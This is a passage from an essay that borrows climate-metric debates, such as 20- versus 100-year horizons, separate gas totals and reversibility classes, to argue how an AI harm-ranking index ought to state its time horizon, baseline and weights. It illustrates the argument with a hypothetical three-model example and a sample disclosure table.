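Ocko and colleagues propose printing the 20-year and 100-year values together in every climate comparison, as doctors do with the two numbers of a blood pressure reading. Their gas car would appear as 115/80 and their petrol car as 95/89, so readers would see that the order depends on the horizon. They use 20 and 100 years because both are already familiar, though they don't claim these are the best choices. They expect new horizons to meet the same resistance as a new metric would.

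Moosmann and Herold object that two conversion rates can't both decide whether a country has met its target, or how many permits a company needs. They compare this to having two very different exchange rates for one currency. This is a good objection for targets and permit trading, which need a single answer, but it matters less for an index that only informs people. If two AI models swap places between the horizons, publishing both scores leaves them unranked, which is accurate. But a government that banned models above a set risk score would need to choose one number.

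Separate totals avoid the conversion. In his article for The Climate Brink, Hausfather calls for one target for carbon dioxide and another for short-lived pollutants such as methane. He argues that a state can meet a combined target by cutting whichever gas is cheaper to cut, although the effect on temperature depends greatly on which gas it chooses.

Howarth and Jacobson agree that governments should report the gases separately, but they also want a common unit, because most readers can't weigh the effects of two gases against each other. In their example, switching from coal to liquefied natural gas lowers carbon dioxide from 102.4 to 83.1 grams per megajoule but raises methane from 0.21 to 0.93 grams.

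A publisher could avoid fixing a horizon by printing, next to the separate totals, the methane weight at which the ranking changes. The switch saves 19.3 grams of carbon dioxide and adds 0.72 grams of methane, so coal is the better fuel if a gram of methane counts for more than about 27 grams of carbon dioxide. Readers could compare that threshold with whichever weight they accept.

Separate figures also let later researchers recalculate the total for a different horizon. The IPCC asked its authors to report each gas individually where possible, but much of the older literature gives only combined 100-year totals, which nobody can convert to another horizon. An AI index that published only its final scores would have the same problem.

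The main case for a single standard is comparability. Moosmann and Herold point out that almost all countries set their Paris targets with GWP-100, so a new metric would mean revising those targets. They also expect that reopening the question would prompt industries to ask for whichever metric makes their own emissions look smallest. The first reason doesn't apply to a new AI index, which has no existing targets to revise. The second applies to AI companies too, and it favours settling on a standard early.

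A standard horizon could also follow from a goal. Stanford University's *Rethinking how to measure methane's climate impact* discusses a 24-year horizon based on the Paris temperature goal. At the 2023 workshop, IPCC experts reasoned similarly about GTP: if warming should peak around 2050, the horizon should be 27 years for emissions in 2023, 26 years for emissions in 2024, and so on. AI policy has no agreed goal of this kind.

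### A sample disclosure

Compilers need to tell readers how they calculated a total as well as how many years it covers. A 100-year total also depends on how long they assume each harm lasts, whether they discount later harm and how they convert different harms into one unit.

An index depends on its baseline as well as its horizon. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming 'well-below' 2C* notes that any conversion between gases holds only for a chosen horizon and a chosen baseline. Suppose a country has large herds of cattle whose methane emissions fall by about 0.3% a year. According to the workshop's experts, those emissions cause no further warming, but they keep the Earth warmer than it would be if they stopped. The country can truthfully report the first fact, and its critics the second. An AI developer could likewise report that a new model does no more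 harm than the one it replaces, while critics compare it with having neither model.

Suppose an index covers three models, P, Q and R, and two kinds of harm from their use in 2026. The rate of fraud losses fades with a time constant of 5 years. Losses from exposed private data stay constant until they end, with a 1% chance of ending each year. All losses are in millions of dollars.

| Model | Fraud, yearly rate at the start | Privacy, yearly rate at the start | Total over 20 years | Total over 100 years |
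|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | 77 | 123 |
| Q | 6 | 2 | 66 | 156 |
| R | 3 | 0.5 | 24 | 47 |

The compilers might publish the 100-year ranking with this disclosure:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Q is most harmful, then P, then R |
| Evidence | Incidents from January to December 2026 |
| Forecast horizon | None; the index leaves out harm from later use |
| Time horizon | 100 years |
| Baseline | The same users with the best rival model |
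| Unit and weights | US dollars; a year of exposed data counts as $100 per person |
| Persistence | Fraud: time constant of 5 years. Privacy: 1% chance of ending each year. Both are assumptions, because the evidence covers only one year |
| Discount rate | None |
| Other choices | R stays last throughout. P becomes more harmful than Q if the time horizon is under 36 years, the yearly chance of ending is above about 3%, the discount rate is above about 2.7%, or a year of exposed data counts as less than about $48 |

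Each figure in the last row assumes that the other entries stay the same. This row is the most useful because a reader who doubts the 100-year horizon can see what result another horizon would give. It also shows that someone could accept the horizon but reject the order of P and Q because they disagree with the price of exposed data.

Compilers could abuse such a row by testing only changes that make no difference. Publishing the first table as well would let outsiders run their own tests. People also repeat rankings without the notes underneath, which is why Ocko and colleagues want their two numbers to be inseparable. The index could do something similar by listing P and Q as "1–2" and R as "3".

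Most existing AI rankings would need a much shorter disclosure. Their compilers would state the weights they used, the dates of their evidence, and that the ranking doesn't add up harm over time.

### Present harms, lasting harms and reversibility

An index could avoid choosing a horizon by giving each model separate scores for present and lasting harms, much as the FLI index has separate domains for current harms and existential safety. In the example, P causes $6 million more fraud a year at the start, and Q causes $1 million more privacy loss a year. Anyone who thinks a dollar a year of the lasting privacy loss matters more than six times as much as a dollar a year of the fading fraud would therefore judge Q worse.

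It is hard to decide where "lasting" begins. Fraud losses that fade within a decade and a permanent dictatorship are easy to classify, but many harms fall in between. The same problem arises with gases. Methane is clearly short-lived and PFC-14 long-lived, but CFC-11, with a lifetime of 52 years, could go in either group. Drawing a dividing line also means choosing a number of years, but that choice affects only the harms close to the line, while the choice of time horizon affects every total.

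Classes of reversibility depend less on time. A simple version might have three:

1. The harm stops when the developer withdraws the model.
2. People can repair the harm, at a cost.
3. Nobody can undo it.

These classes can capture effects that an index misses at any horizon. At the 2023 workshop, the climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte mentioned that carbon dioxide makes the ocean more acidic, with irreversible consequences for the deep sea. GWP counts only radiative forcing, so it would omit this effect even if its horizon were extended from 100 years to 500.

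The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025, considers irreversibility but doesn't measure it in years. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists features that help to identify a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These include whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, how fast it could happen, and whether it could set off further harms. The Code doesn't give reversibility a score or a weight, so nobody could use this feature to rank two models.

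Reversibility also affects reporting deadlines under the Code. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days if the incident involved a death. Death is also irreversible, so the deadlines presumably reflect how urgently the authorities need to respond as well as how long the harm will last. The only other dates companies give under the Code are forecast horizons, which estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any they have now.

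These classes leave out the size of a harm, which is a weakness in an index. One death and the end of democracy both belong in the third class. If compilers ranked models by class alone, a model with a tiny chance of causing one death would rank as worse than a model that empties a million bank accounts. If they instead decided how many emptied accounts equal one death, they would be using exchange rates again. Some harms are also reversible only in theory. A company could replace the vulnerable software in an old factory tomorrow but may not do so for 20 years.

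Reversibility works better as a label than as a score. In the sample disclosure, the compilers could add that most victims of fraud can recover financially, but nobody can make exposed medical records secret again. That would help explain why the two harms differ so much in persistence, without readers having to trust a figure.

### Does a stated horizon suggest false precision?

Critics could object that printing "100 years" beside a ranking makes the ranking look measured, although nobody has observed the harm from a modern chatbot for even a decade. A careful-looking table of assumptions might lead readers to trust a number they would otherwise have treated as an opinion.

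An index that adds up harm over time depends on a horizon even when none is stated. The 20-year and 100-year totals for P and Q come from the same estimates, and a reader who saw only one ranking, with no horizon, couldn't tell that the other existed.

For an index that simply gives weights to several scores, the reply goes too far. Such an index does contain an exchange rate between its components, but the exchange rate doesn't correspond to any one horizon. In the example, P and Q tie when a dollar a year of privacy loss counts six times as much as a dollar a year of fraud. At least three sets of assumptions lead to that ratio:

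| Yearly chance that the privacy loss ends | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 years |
| 1% | 36 years |
| about 3% | 100 years |

Compilers who chose the ratio by judgement couldn't say which row they meant, and may not have had any row in mind. If critics made them state a horizon, they would have to invent one, which would create the false precision that the objection warns about. They should publish the weights and state that the index has no time horizon.

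In greenhouse-gas reporting, every country multiplies its methane emissions by 28, although experts at the 2023 workshop put the uncertainty in such metrics at around 40%. Using the same number keeps the totals comparable, and it does little damage as long as readers know that 28 is an agreed value. AI developers could likewise agree on a standard persistence for each kind of harm, but those figures could be wrong by far more than 40%, judging by the thirtyfold spread for persuasion.

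With errors that large, compilers should give a range for persistence and check which pairs of models keep the same order across it. If they put the yearly chance that the privacy loss ends between 0.1% and 5%, they could still rank R as the least harmful of the three, but they would have to leave P and Q tied.
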